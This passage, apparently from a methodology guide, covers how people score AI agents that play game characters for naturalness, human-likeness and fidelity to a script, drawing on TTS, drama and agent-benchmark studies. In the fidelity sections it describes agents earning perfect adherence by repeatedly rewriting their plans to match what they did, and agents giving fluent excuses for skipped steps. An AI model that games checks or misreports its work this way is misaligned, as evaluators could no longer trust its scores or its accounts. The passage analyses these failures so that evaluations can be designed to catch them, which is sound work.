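In the original test, nobody gave any recording from the top 11 systems a 1. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points, almost a third of the distance from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale regardless of absolute quality. Listeners in the smallest test still chose high scores more often than low ones, so the bias was only partial.

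Some of the fall could instead be due to chance. Cooper and Yamagishi picked the top systems by their original scores, and a system that scored high partly by chance would tend to score lower in any second test. But each original score was an average of 304 ratings, so chance would rarely have raised it by much more than 0.1 points.

The same bias may explain why the reported score of one well-known system, Tacotron 2, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, sentences and training data all differed, so the comparison proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from a study that Cooper and Yamagishi cite, in which researchers replayed three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order but scored a full point lower than before.

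A sentry who averages 4.2 among clumsy agents could therefore average 3 among good ones with the same speech. Shuffling the clips helps with contrast effects but not with this problem, because every rater still hears the same range. Cooper and colleagues conclude that scores from separate tests are not comparable and that researchers should put rival systems into the same test. Adding a few fixed reference clips to every session is sensible, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which scores shifted with the mix of other recordings even though the reference clips stayed the same.

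### Whether the scale still separates near-human voices

Cooper and colleagues say there is abundant evidence that basic MOS tests of naturalness have become saturated. *Audio Turing Test* (2025) similarly describes a ceiling effect, in which the best voices all score so close to human speech that their scores don't distinguish them.

A large part of this problem seems to be which other voices listeners hear in the same test. Listeners distinguished only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems when they heard all 187 systems, but 25 when they heard only the best. The number of ratings per system rose only from 304 to 384, which is too little to explain the change. Leaving out poor performances is therefore a good way to find differences between good ones, as long as nobody then reads a low score as a sign of poor quality.

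A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a voice passes for human. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to rate voices from 0 to 100 alongside a human reference recording, a method known as MUSHRA. In a second task, listeners heard one recording at a time and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. The table shows some of the results for conversational speech.

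| Voice | Rating (MUSHRA) | Listeners called it human |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 85.4 | 71.5% |
| Human actors | 74.8 | 70.7% |
| ElevenLabs | 80.4 | 69.9% |
| F5-TTS | 70.8 | 50.3% |
| XTTS | 76.6 | 41.8% |

XTTS was rated slightly higher than the human actors but passed for human far less often. F5-TTS was rated lower than XTTS but passed more often. Varadhan and colleagues suspect that raters reward similarity to the reference recording and overlook small faults that reveal a synthetic voice. They used a 100-point scale, so their results are only indirect evidence about five-point scales. The two commercial voices passed for human as often as the actors did, and synthetic voices may well have improved since.

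In a follow-up, 15 raters also picked their reasons from a list of nine. For open-source voices, they most often chose a digital sound (36.1%), unnatural pauses (22.8%) and flat delivery (20.6%). For real people, the figures were 6.9%, 4.0% and 2.2%. A fixed list leaves out any cue the researchers didn't think of, but the raters' choices show developers what to repair, unlike an average rating of 76.6.

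Pass/fail ratings can also hit a ceiling. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents with a simulated caller. Seven reviewers judged 50 calls on whether the caller's words were realistic, whether the voice sounded human and whether the caller stuck to the assigned goal. All 50 calls passed on all three. Yet automatic checks later rejected 12% of the benchmark's calls, almost always because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions. At that rate, all 50 calls in a random sample would pass the automatic checks only about once in 600 samples. The reviewed calls may have been easier than the rest or already filtered, or the reviewers may have been lenient.

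### Whole conversations

A voice that sounds human for one sentence may not sound human in conversation. Li and colleagues collected 2,968 judgements from 397 people who listened to short dialogues in English or Chinese and decided whether the second speaker was human. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. For the nine AI systems, the rate ranged from 7% to 31%.

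To find out why, the researchers had crowd workers rate the dialogues from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, and experts reviewed the ratings. The systems were close to people on logical coherence, remembering what the other speaker had said, and pronunciation. They did much worse on rhythm, intonation, stress, fillers and emotion. Raters who saw only a transcript of these dialogues would have missed most of what sounded wrong. The systems included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best models, so today's gap may be smaller.

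Bad timing can't explain these results, because the researchers evened out the gaps between speakers and left out many human conversations with interruptions. This stopped raters from identifying the machines by delays from slow internet connections. It also means that a sentry who paused for three seconds before every reply would not lose marks on this test, although players would notice the pauses at once.

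### Movement, gesture and silence

The sentry also has to walk to the cart, search it and turn towards the rider, and the four meanings apply to these movements too. An agent could cross the yard exactly as a person would but have no reason to go there, or it could take a sensible route to the cart but spin on the spot at every corner.

Sound can influence how people judge movement, so it helps to have raters watch the clip in silence and judge only whether a person might have moved like that. To test separately whether the gestures fit the speech, the researcher can show each clip twice, once with its own speech and once with speech from another part of the scene. If raters don't prefer the matching version, the gestures are generic, even if they look human.

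Drama research shows why a program can't simply compare an actor's gestures with a correct answer. *HAMLET* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models act out plays and handle props. Before each line, a separate model decides whether the character should answer at once, answer after thought or stay silent, and whether to add a physical action. Five experts in writing or drama labelled thousands of such moments. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.66 for quick answers, 0.63 for considered answers and 0.58 for silence.

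Those figures probably overstate agreement, because the researchers kept only the moments on which at least four of the five experts agreed and appear to have calculated kappa from those. They didn't score physical actions, because a character in a given scene might reasonably act in many different ways or not at all. The sentry could refuse the bribe by pushing the purse away, turning his back or not moving, so raters can judge whether his gesture is convincing but not whether it was the right one.

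### Judging a whole scene

Jiang and colleagues also had their experts judge complete performances, on the grounds that an odd line may be preparing a later twist. The experts used three criteria:

- Character performance covers whether the characters are consistent, have some depth and speak in a way that sounds natural for them.
- Narrative quality covers whether the plot advances, makes sense and holds the reader's interest.
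- Interaction experience covers flow, pacing and immersion.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for character performance, 0.724 for narrative quality and 0.703 for interaction experience, each from 3,150 judgements. All three are high enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. The 1-to-5 scale compared two performances. A 1 meant that the first was significantly better, a 3 meant a tie, and a 5 meant that the second was significantly better, so a poor second performance could still receive a 5 if the first was much worse.

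Other features of the study would have raised agreement. The seven models that produced the plays differed widely in ability, with overall scores from about 35 to 79 on the project's leaderboard, and experts could leave a comparison blank if they were unsure. They also read the plays as text, so they didn't have to agree about voice or gesture.

The three criteria may not measure different things. Jiang and colleagues trained a model judge on the experts' scores and used it to rank 23 models. For 22 of them, the three English scores were within two points of each other on a 100-point scale. Good models may do everything well, or the similar scores may reflect a halo effect.

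Meng and Chen (2026), in *PsyAgent*, separate two meanings of "natural" more directly. Their system gives a language model a personality and a social setting. In a small blinded study, people rated naturalness and consistency with the persona on separate 1-to-7 scales.

Their main automatic measure is a poor substitute for such ratings. The model fills in a 120-item personality questionnaire in character, and its score is 100 minus the average distance from the intended profile on five traits. The system raised this score by 11.7 points for a small model and by 0.9 for a model about three times the size. A character who was exactly average on every trait would score 70, because the intended profiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The questionnaire also measures how a character describes itself rather than how it behaves, so an agent could report that the sentry is calm and then play him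 as panicked.

### Three experts and 15 conversations

*MCPDial* (Alavi, Rao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the watchtower scene. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write conversations between a Minecraft player and a character in the game, with commands for the character to carry out, such as handing over a pickaxe. Three experts scored 60 of the conversations from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Average score | Average difference between two raters |
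|---|---|---|
| Player fits the persona | 4.08 | 0.96 |
| Game character fits the persona | 4.30 | 0.60 |
| Commands are appropriate | 4.21 | 0.83 |
| Flow and overall quality | 4.13 | 1.13 |

The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.42. Raters A and B also had an unweighted kappa of 0.42 for the 20 varied watchtowers, but their scores differed by only 0.45 points on average. The paper gives one kappa for all four criteria and doesn't specify whether it is weighted, so the average differences are more informative. By that measure, the experts agreed most on whether the game character stayed in character and least on flow, the criterion closest to fluency.

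A difference of 1.13 is large when most scores are high. Suppose 50% of the scores for flow were 5s, 25% were 4s, 15% were 3s, 8% were 2s and 2% were 1s. The average would be 4.13, as in the study, and two raters who drew scores at random from this pool would differ by 1.09 on average. The experts' actual scores may have been spread differently, but their agreement on flow could easily have been no better than chance.

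The agreement figures are also based on fewer conversations than the total suggests. Each expert scored 30 conversations and shared 15 with each colleague, which adds up to 60 different conversations only if all three experts shared the same 15. With so few shared conversations, one or two unusual ones could change the averages noticeably. *Autorubric*'s kappa of 0.87 for naturalness is much higher, but it measures agreement with labels that a language model wrote.

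Finally, the experts were the researchers themselves. They knew that a model had written the conversations, and they had an interest in the result. Their average scores above 4 are therefore weaker evidence of quality than the same scores from outsiders would be.

### When a realistic surface hides the main failure

An agent can look and sound natural and still fail at its main task. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that play the user in tests of companion chatbots, which offer emotional support. These simulated users tend to tell their secrets to any chatbot that asks, so a chatbot can score well by asking many questions instead of earning trust. The researchers trained a simulated user that opens up only after the chatbot has listened well, and that withdraws if the chatbot lectures or offends.

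A model judge scored realism on six qualities, each from 1 to 10. The rubric asks whether the messages read like those of a real person typing on a phone. By design, it ignores whether the user reveals too much, which a separate audit tracks turn by turn. In that audit, when the chatbot deliberately upset the user, one untrained model playing the user still revealed its most private material in 32% to 37% of conversations, compared with 3% to 8% for the models that held back properly.

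When Liu and colleagues replaced their reference user simulator with GPT-5.1 following written instructions, all 12 chatbots scored higher, by about half a point on average, but their ranking barely changed.

The rubric also encouraged a new fault, messages that were too short. If most of a user's messages were long, the judge had to give at most 4 for human-likeness, regardless of anything else. This rule was meant to catch wordy models, but no similar rule covered messages that were too short. In the released family of simulators, 53.5% of messages had eight Chinese characters or fewer, compared with 27.1% for real people.

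Human raters saw a real conversation and two possible next messages, and they mistook the trained simulator's message for the real person's in 37.8% of judgements, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. When they compared whole conversations, they found the simulator more human than a rival model in 68.3% of judgements, but beating another model is an easier standard than passing for a person. All five raters belonged to the project team, so outsiders should repeat both tests.

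Adding the missing criterion, depth of disclosure, may lower agreement, but that is no reason to leave it out. When the five raters sorted 145 personal disclosures into three levels of depth, their majority choice matched the original label for 77% of the shallow ones but only 35% of the deepest, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

A sentry could fail in the same way if the merchant asks how many soldiers are inside and the sentry tells him in a warm, believable voice. The reply could earn a 5 for both human-likeness and fluency. Raters would catch the failure with a separate yes-or-no item on whether the sentry revealed anything a guard should keep secret.

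### Telling raters that the performer is a machine

Raters who know they are scoring a machine may look for faults or be generous because they expect little, and the judges of the Minecraft settlements did both.

Cooper and Yamagishi told all their new listeners that every voice was computer-generated, although 5 of the top 11 "systems" were recordings of people. Listeners still recognised quality, and the largest rise in any system's score, 0.15 points, went to a professional audiobook reader. But there was no comparison group without the label, so it's unclear whether the reader would have scored even higher without it.

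Asking people to look for a machine also makes them suspicious of humans. In Varadhan and colleagues' four sets of recordings, listeners called between 22% and 29% of the real human speech artificial. A synthetic voice that passes as human 70% of the time may therefore be doing about as well as a person, but an evaluation can show this only if it includes human performances in the same test. Raters' familiarity with AI also affects their judgments. In Li and colleagues' game, the people most familiar with AI identified the speaker correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. An agent playing a sentry could therefore seem less human to a panel of AI researchers than to a panel of ordinary players.

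A simple experiment would measure how telling raters that an AI plays the sentry affects their scores. The researcher shows the same clips, some of the agent and some of a human player, to two randomly chosen groups, and tells only one group that an AI plays the sentry. If the informed group scores both the agent and the human 0.5 points lower, the label has made raters harsher in general and hasn't helped them distinguish the agent from the human. For the main evaluation, raters should know whatever the eventual audience will know. If players will see a notice that an AI controls the sentry, raters should see it too.

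## Scoring fidelity to a script or plan

Fidelity looks like the easiest of the three criteria to score, because a rater can hold the script beside the trace and compare them. But raters who agree about everything the agent did can still choose very different levels. Suppose the sentry's script has these ten steps:

1. Challenge the merchant.
2. Ask where he is going.
3. Search the cart.
4. Ask about a sealed crate.
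5. Refuse the bribe.
6. Let the merchant go.
7. Check the rider's pass.
8. Hear the rider's news of a raid.
9. Light the signal fire.
10. Send the rider to wake the village.

The agent performs steps 1 to 6 and adds a chat with the merchant about the harvest. It hears the rider's news before checking his pass, so step 8 comes before step 7. Then it lights the fire and stops before the ending. The table shows four ways to count this performance, assuming that 90% or more earns a 5, 75% to 89% a 4, 50% to 74% a 3, 25% to 49% a 2, and anything lower a 1.

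| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps performed | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 |
| Longest sequence of steps in the scripted order | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 |
| Share of steps, with the ending worth four ordinary steps | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 |
| Every step in order, or fail | Fail | 1 |

The longest sequence has 8 steps because it can include step 7 or step 8, but not both. All four counts are correct. If a rubric's only criterion is how closely the agent followed the script, each rater has to choose which count to use.

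### Doing a step and doing it well

Psychotherapy researchers have a similar problem, because a trial shows little about a treatment if the therapists did something else. They call the match between the planned treatment and the delivered one treatment integrity, and its parts include adherence and competence. Waltz, Addis and colleagues (1993) defined adherence as how far a therapist used the methods that the manual prescribes and avoided those that it forbids, and competence as how skilfully the therapist used the prescribed methods. For example, a sentry who refuses the bribe in a bored voice has adhered to step five without performing it competently.

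The watchtower rubric already scores most of what therapists call competence under naturalness. A badly acted refusal should therefore count as a full step under fidelity and lose marks under naturalness.

An agent that writes its own plan can follow a bad plan exactly, so Agent GPA, the set of model judges that Jia and colleagues built, scores plan adherence separately from plan quality. When the researchers reduced each judge's scores to "failure" or "no failure", these two judges flagged the same cases barely more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.05). Failures of plan quality were rare, which limits how high that kappa could have been, but the result gives no evidence that the two judges were measuring the same thing.

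*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead combines several qualities into one verdict. The benchmark tests agents that use images and software tools to help a user, who is played by a language model following a script of numbered rounds. A model judge passes this simulated user only if it made every scripted request, sounded natural, stayed consistent and sent the right images. The simulated user gets the same failing verdict for sounding robotic as for skipping half the requests.

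One person also gave the user a single pass or fail in each of 100 conversations. The person and the judge agreed on 77 of them, but kappa was only 0.14. Kappa was this low partly because the person failed just ten users. But the judge failed 21, including only four of the person's ten. The person also applied a lenient standard that allowed mild unnaturalness. Because the person gave one verdict for everything, we can't tell whether the two disagreed about the script or the style. Three experts who labelled whether the *agent* had completed its task in the same conversations reached a kappa of 0.78.

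### Steps, wording and order

Dividing the script more finely can change the score even if the performance stays the same. If the designer splits the ending into "call the rider back" and "send him to the village", the agent has performed 9 of 11 steps, or 82%, and its coverage level drops from 5 to 4.

An all-or-nothing check is even more sensitive. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan, gave it back to them as text, and let them choose one action at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the planned order. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, DeepSeek-V4 fully followed 36.7% of its plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, the second figure would be about 23%, so the number of steps could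 explain the whole drop. For the smaller Gemma-4-26B, the figure fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, where the same calculation predicts about 36%, so that model seems to have followed each step less reliably when its plans were longer.

The designer should fix the list of steps before anyone scores, and should use the same test each time to decide what counts as a step. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a good test. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, has language models narrate interactive stories based on films, and describes each plot step by what happens, the visible event that starts it, and the lasting change it leaves in the story. By this test, walking to the woodpile isn't a step, because nothing changes for the village until the fire burns.

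Raters should judge a paraphrase by its effect. MM-ToolSandBox instructs its judge to let the simulated user reword a request or add details, but to fail a message that omits something the agent needs, such as one that sends images without specifying what to extract. The same rule can apply to the sentry's lines, so that any wording counts if it changes the scene in the way the script requires. "Keep your silver" counts as refusing the bribe, but "Not here" doesn't, because the merchant could reasonably try again round the corner. The script should mark any line that has to be exact, such as a password.

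Usually only some of the order in a numbered script matters, though the numbering also implies that all of it does. Lighting the fire makes sense only after the news of the raid, but the sentry might check the rider's pass before or after hearing him out. NCP-Bench lists the necessary orders separately, for example that a betrayal must come after the alliance it breaks. Raters of the scene should likewise get a short list of pairs of steps whose order matters, and ignore the order of the others. Here the list might require the search to come before the merchant leaves and the news to come before the fire. The nine steps the agent performed form 36 pairs, and the only reversed pair isn't on the list.

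### Additions and justified departures

Some raters will see the chat about the harvest as a departure from the script, and others as good acting. Waltz and colleagues' approach to therapy manuals helps here because it allows for behaviour that a manual neither requires nor forbids. Oota and colleagues apply much the same idea in a rubric for a model judge, which ignores extra actions unless they replace or prevent a planned step. In one trace they print, an agent planned to carry two pillows to a sofa one after the other, but tried to pick up the second before putting down the first. It later went back for the second pillow as planned, so the early attempt would not lower its score.

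MM-ToolSandBox gives its simulated users less freedom. A user fails if it repeats a request the agent has already handled, because the repetition wastes the agent's turns. For the sentry, a reasonable rule is that an addition counts against the agent only if it contradicts the script, makes the agent miss a step or does something the script forbids. Under this rule, the harvest chat is acceptable, but telling the merchant how many soldiers are in the tower would count against the agent.

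The Agent GPA prompt gives conflicting instructions for justified omissions. An agent can earn the top level despite changing its plan if it explained the change and an unforeseen outside event caused it. But the prompt ends by instructing the judge that leaving out a required subtask always counts as a failure of adherence. If a website is down and the agent explains why it skipped that source, a judge could follow either instruction.

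Requiring an explanation also favours agents that write notes as they work. An actor can't step out of the scene to justify a missing line, and an agent can give a fluent excuse for something it forgot. Raters should therefore judge a missing step by the evidence in the trace. If the merchant never offers a bribe, the sentry cannot refuse one, and raters should remove that step from the list for this performance. If the merchant offers one and the sentry changes the subject, the step is missing, whatever the agent writes afterwards. Ma and colleagues have a similar rule in MM-ToolSandBox. In some of their scripts, the user gives a wrong detail and corrects it in a later round, but may skip the correction if the agent notices the mistake first.

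### Plans that change along the way

When an agent revises its plan partway through a task, a rater has to know which version to use. Agent GPA's judge compares each part of the work with the plan in effect at the time, and Oota and colleagues instruct their judge to do the same. This is fair to an agent that changes its plan after learning something new, but it also gives a perfect score to an agent that keeps rewriting its plan to match what it is doing.

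Oota and colleagues' results suggest how easily this can happen. They ran each model with several planning methods, and the table shows the results of three of these for DeepSeek-V4 on the household tasks.

| Way of planning | Planned steps completed | Tasks with the whole plan completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan once and never revise it | 87% | 59% | 56% |
| Revise the remaining plan after each step | 100% | 100% | 63% |
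| Divide the task into subgoals for separate workers | 81% | 37% | 84% |

All three models in the study completed 100% of their steps when they could revise the plan as they went, probably because the final plan contained only steps that the agent had carried out. The 87% figure for the fixed plan is more informative about fidelity.

The remedy depends on who wrote the plan. If the agent wrote it, raters can score each part of the run against the plan as it stood at the time, but the report should also give the number of revisions. If someone else wrote it, it should stay in force until that person changes it, so the agent playing the sentry has no authority to decide that the scene ends with the fire.

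In interactive drama, a human player may do something that makes the next scripted line absurd, so scoring fidelity requires a compromise. *IBSEN* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a "director" model writes an outline and lines for a cast of "actor" models. When a player departs from the outline, the director rewrites it but keeps the same plot objectives. Raters could score such a play against the objectives and ignore the discarded lines. They should not rely on the system's own record of which objectives it met, because in the paper's tests the system marked an objective as complete after nine turns of dialogue even if the characters hadn't reached it.

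Limiting the size of each revision is another safeguard. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama*, let their system change one unfinished plot point or add a new one at a time. Without the limit, the model tended to introduce plot points that were incoherent or unrelated to the original story. Such a limit also helps raters, who can follow a script changed in two places more easily than one the agent has rewritten.

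### Missing evidence and good outcomes

Some steps in a plan produce no visible action. The plan for the two pillows included looking around for the second one, but the agent had already seen it beside the first. Oota and colleagues' program leaves out steps that don't correspond to any action. Step 8 of the sentry's script has the same flaw, because nobody can see a character hear something. The designer should replace it with an observable action, such as asking the rider how far away the raiders are, or drop it.

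The "cannot judge" option covers steps that the recording missed, but sometimes the plan itself is missing. Jia and colleagues scored plan adherence in only one of their three sets of traces, because the agents in the other two didn't write out their plans where a judge could read them.

When a performance stops early, raters need a rule for deciding who is responsible for the missing steps. MM-ToolSandBox doesn't hold the simulated user responsible for undelivered rounds if the agent it was talking to got stuck. Likewise, the sentry's last four steps should not be scored if the rider's software crashed before he arrived, but they count as missing if the sentry used up the time chatting about the harvest.

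Success is a poor guide to fidelity. In the table above, the agent that divided its task into subgoals solved the most tasks but completed the smallest share of its plan. Similarly, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber reviewed 36 psychotherapy studies in 2010 and found that neither therapists' adherence nor their competence had much connection with how well patients did. Raters who know the result was good can still forget what the agent skipped. For example, someone who knows that the village survived the raid may forgive the missing ending.

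MM-ToolSandBox may show a trace of this problem. GPT-5.4 played the user throughout, yet its pass rate correlated with that of the agent it was talking to (0.81). Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that their simulated user and their judges are reliable. But the correlation could also arise if weak agents made the script harder to follow, or if the judge marked the user down for conversations that went badly, although the judge's instructions forbid this.

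In their rubric, Oota and colleagues tell the judge not to infer that a step happened because the task succeeded. For human raters, a stronger precaution is to have them score fidelity before they learn the outcome. In the watchtower scene, the video would end before it shows whether the village was ready.

### Five anchors for the sentry's script

To apply these rules, the designer has to decide in advance which steps are essential, which orders are required, and which acts, if any, are forbidden. Here the essential steps might be refusing the bribe, lighting the fire and sending the rider to the village. The required orders are the two given earlier, and a forbidden act might be revealing how many soldiers are inside.

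A major departure is then a missing essential step, a broken order from the list or a forbidden act. A minor departure is any other missing step, and three minor departures count as one major departure. The anchors follow from these definitions:

| Level | Anchor for fidelity to the script |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three or more major departures |
| 2 | Two major departures |
| 3 | One major departure |
| 4 | No major departure, but one or two minor ones |
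| 5 | No departures |

Before counting, raters remove from the list any steps that circumstances made impossible or that nobody could observe. A partly performed step counts as performed if it had its intended effect on the scene. If an essential step is missing, raters don't also count it as out of order. At levels 1 to 3, any remaining minor departures don't affect the score.

The agent's performance scores a 3. The missing ending is its one major departure, and the reversed pair and the harvest chat don't lower the score. The same performance would score a 2 if the designer had required the sentry to check the rider's pass before listening to him, or a 4 if the ending weren't essential. The score still depends on the designer's opinion of what matters, but every rater applies that same opinion.

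The allowances suit a script of about ten steps. Missing three small steps out of forty is a much better performance than missing three out of ten, so the designer would need to allow more missed steps in a longer script.

### How far people and models agree on adherence

On Agent GPA's 0-to-3 scale, a 3 for plan adherence requires the agent to have completed every step or to have justified each change. A 0 means that it left out, reordered or replaced several steps without a meaningful explanation. On 117 traces from a research agent, Jia and colleagues compared the judge with human scores:

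| | Development traces | Test traces |
|---|---|---|
| Model and people, plan adherence (kappa) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Model and people, plan quality (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| People with each other, all six criteria | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The judge agreed with people more about whether the agent followed its plan than about whether the plan was good. We would expect this, because the trace contains a written standard for adherence but not for plan quality. The judge was also more consistent on adherence across repeated runs, with an alpha of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for plan quality under the original prompt.

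The human figure of 0.67 covers all six criteria together, and people may have agreed much better than that on adherence, so the comparison doesn't show that the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other. The paper also calls the human figure an "agreement rate" without specifying the coefficient. The human scores may not be fully independent. The main text says one person scored each trace and another verified the scores, which is easier than scoring from scratch, but an appendix describes three people grading the traces.

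The judge can also assign the right level for the wrong reasons, so it helps to know whether it found the actual errors. On the test traces, it caught 58 of 65 known adherence errors, but only about half of the errors it flagged matched known ones. Jia and colleagues found that some of the others were real errors that the original annotators had missed, so the judge's true precision is probably higher.

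Raters agreed much less on a seemingly similar question in Oota and colleagues' study. Two annotators read 100 traces from the household tasks and judged whether the agent had preserved the structure of its plan. They agreed on 71% of the traces (kappa 0.35). The researchers' program, which checks whether every step occurred in order, had kappas of 0.31 and 0.34 with the two annotators.

Oota and colleagues point out that the program differed from the people about as much as they differed from each other, but this is weak support for the program. When two people agree this poorly, matching either of them to the same degree doesn't show that a verdict is correct. This matters because the study's main claim depends on the program. According to the abstract, 22% to 45% of agents kept to their plans on three sets of tasks, but one of the nine results behind that range was 12%, for Gemma-4-26B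 on software repairs.

Agreement was probably low partly because the question asked for a yes-or-no verdict on a whole plan, which can depend on a single disputed step. If two people agree about 95% of individual steps, and their disagreements fall at random, they will agree on every step of a six-step plan only 74% of the time. The annotators could have agreed on nearly every step and still have produced a kappa of 0.35. Recording their judgement of each step would have shown whether they did.

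### Checking a plot turn by turn

NCP-Bench turns each plot into commitments that a judge can check after every reply, which avoids an overall judgement. An invariant must remain true for part of the story, an ordering puts one event before another, and an achievement has to happen eventually. In the sentry's script, keeping the number of soldiers secret would be an invariant, hearing the news before lighting the fire would be an ordering, and waking the village would be an achievement.

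In each of the benchmark's 100 stories, a language model narrates while another plays a character who tries to disrupt the plot, for example by skipping ahead or denying something that has already happened. After every reply, a model auditor checks for conflicts with established facts, with the commitments, or with what the player just did. If it finds one, it checks again before ending the story. A story succeeds only if the narrator reaches every achievement without a conflict.

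Very few did. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of stories. All six models tested are well behind today's best, so current narrators may last longer. The scoring is also strict. A narrator with about a 4% chance of a conflict in each reply would get through 20 turns without one in only 42% of stories, so a rater giving a single level to the first 20 turns might well have thought that GPT-5.2 stuck to the plot.

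A fidelity score should count omissions as well as violations, because a narrator that never moves the story forward has few chances to contradict it. Similarly, a sentry who stands silently at his post breaks no invariant. In these results, GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but got through 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted only 16 turns and got through 15%. If both omissions and violations are counted, the agent in the ten-step example committed no violations and missed one achievement.

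Holding an agent to its script can also make it less responsive to its partner. Ma and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o-mini with a more elaborate memory on NCP-Bench. The share of stories that ended in a broken commitment fell from 26% to 4%, but the share that ended because the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. Some of this rise was almost inevitable, since a story that avoids one kind of conflict has more time to run into another. The researchers suspect that the memory system summarised the players' actions so briefly that the narrator lost track of them. A rubric for the sentry should therefore check whether he responds to what the merchant does. Otherwise, an agent could earn a 5 by reciting its lines while ignoring the merchant.

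The choice of auditor affected the scores for broken commitments more than those for conflicts with established facts. With the same narrator, three auditors found broken commitments in 26%, 32% and 41% of stories, and conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67%. Human experts who reviewed 100 final results disputed four, all borderline cases in which a fact might legitimately have changed. Since 95 of those 100 stories had ended in a conflict, the review mainly tested for false alarms. It offers less assurance that the auditor caught every conflict when it occurred.

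### Step checklists and a single level

Most of these difficulties seem to favour a checklist of steps, because it shows exactly where two raters disagree, while overall scores of 3 and 5 don't. But experience with therapists makes the case for checklists less clear.

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) uses both methods to check whether a counsellor is practising motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Raters listen to part of a session and count specific behaviours, such as questions and reflections, which are statements that say back what the client meant. They also give global scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and partnership.

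Theresa Moyers and colleagues tested an early version in 2005, when the global scores still ran from 1 to 7. Raters agreed less closely on those scores than on most of the counts, and they agreed best on simple counts such as the number of questions. In a 2016 test of the fourth version, which has five-point global scores, four trained students scored 50 recordings. Agreement was good or excellent on all the global scores and on all but two of the measures based on the behaviour counts: how often the counsellor emphasised the client's freedom to choose, and the share of reflections that were "complex", meaning that they added something to what the client had said.

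This is probably because questions are easy to recognize, while deciding whether a reflection adds something takes as much judgement as giving a global score. In the sentry's script, "light the fire" is easy to score, like a question, while "refuse the bribe" can be as hard to score as a complex reflection, depending on how the agent words it.

Totals can also hide disagreement. If one rater thinks the sentry skipped the search and another thinks he skipped the crate, both record nine steps out of ten and appear to agree perfectly. Researchers should calculate agreement for each step across many performances instead of comparing totals.

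Conversely, raters can agree on almost every step of a checklist and still assign different levels. Suppose the sentry does call "Ride on!" to the rider at the end, without mentioning the village, and performs everything else as written. One rater counts this as the ending and gives a 5, while another doesn't and gives a 3. They agree on nine of the ten steps, but their levels are two apart because the disputed step is essential. The designer could narrow the gap by treating a half-performed essential step as a minor departure, but raters would then have another boundary to disagree about.

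For a script with identifiable steps, it is still better for raters to fill in the checklist and let the anchors determine the level. The report can then give agreement on both the checklist and the level, so readers can see whether raters disagreed about the facts or about a single important step. A direct global score suits a loose brief better, such as "play a suspicious guard", where any list of steps would be arbitrary.

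As with the Minecraft settlements, a separate global score from a few raters can show whether the checklist leaves out something important, as long as they give the score before seeing the checklist.

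## Turning several raters' scores into a result

Six raters who each have time for 30 watchtowers can produce 180 scores for soundness. The organiser of the evaluation can spread that effort in different ways:

| Design | Towers scored | Scores per tower |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater scores every tower | 30 | 6 |
| Raters overlap in part | 60 | 3 |
| One rater per tower | 180 | 1 |

Differences in severity cancel out if every rater scores every tower, as the judges did with the entries in the Minecraft settlement competition. They don't cancel out if the raters' assignments only partly overlap, as in AUV-BENCH's web page ratings. In that case, the organiser can rotate the raters so that each pair has 12 towers in common, which lets a researcher calculate alpha and estimate which raters are harsh.

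The third design covers the most towers but gives no information about agreement. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used this design to check its model judges. In the benchmark, agents plan household tasks and learn about missing tools and the user's dislikes only when a plan runs into them. Eight annotators with PhD-level training each scored 30 traces on 1-to-5 scales, 240 in all. No two annotators scored the same trace, so their agreement can't be calculated.

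Liu and colleagues instead compared each human score with the average of three model judges. More than 80% of the scores were within one point of that average, and on six of the eight criteria at least 60% matched it exactly. These percentages are hard to interpret without a figure for agreement between human raters or the spread of the scores.

One strength of the design is that each annotator scored ten models' plans for the same three tasks, so a harsh annotator would have lowered all ten models' scores. One score per trace can be enough to compare agents if each rater scores every agent on the same tasks.

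### What averaging removes

Suppose each score is the tower's true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with the other raters' errors. Let T be the variance of true quality across towers and E the variance of one rater's error. A single rater's reliability is then r = T / (T + E). Averaging k raters leaves T unchanged and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is:

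R = T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

In units where T + E = 1, T equals r and E equals 1 − r, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The earlier conversion from a panel's ICC to a single rater's is the same formula solved for r. For a single-rater reliability of 0.33, it gives:

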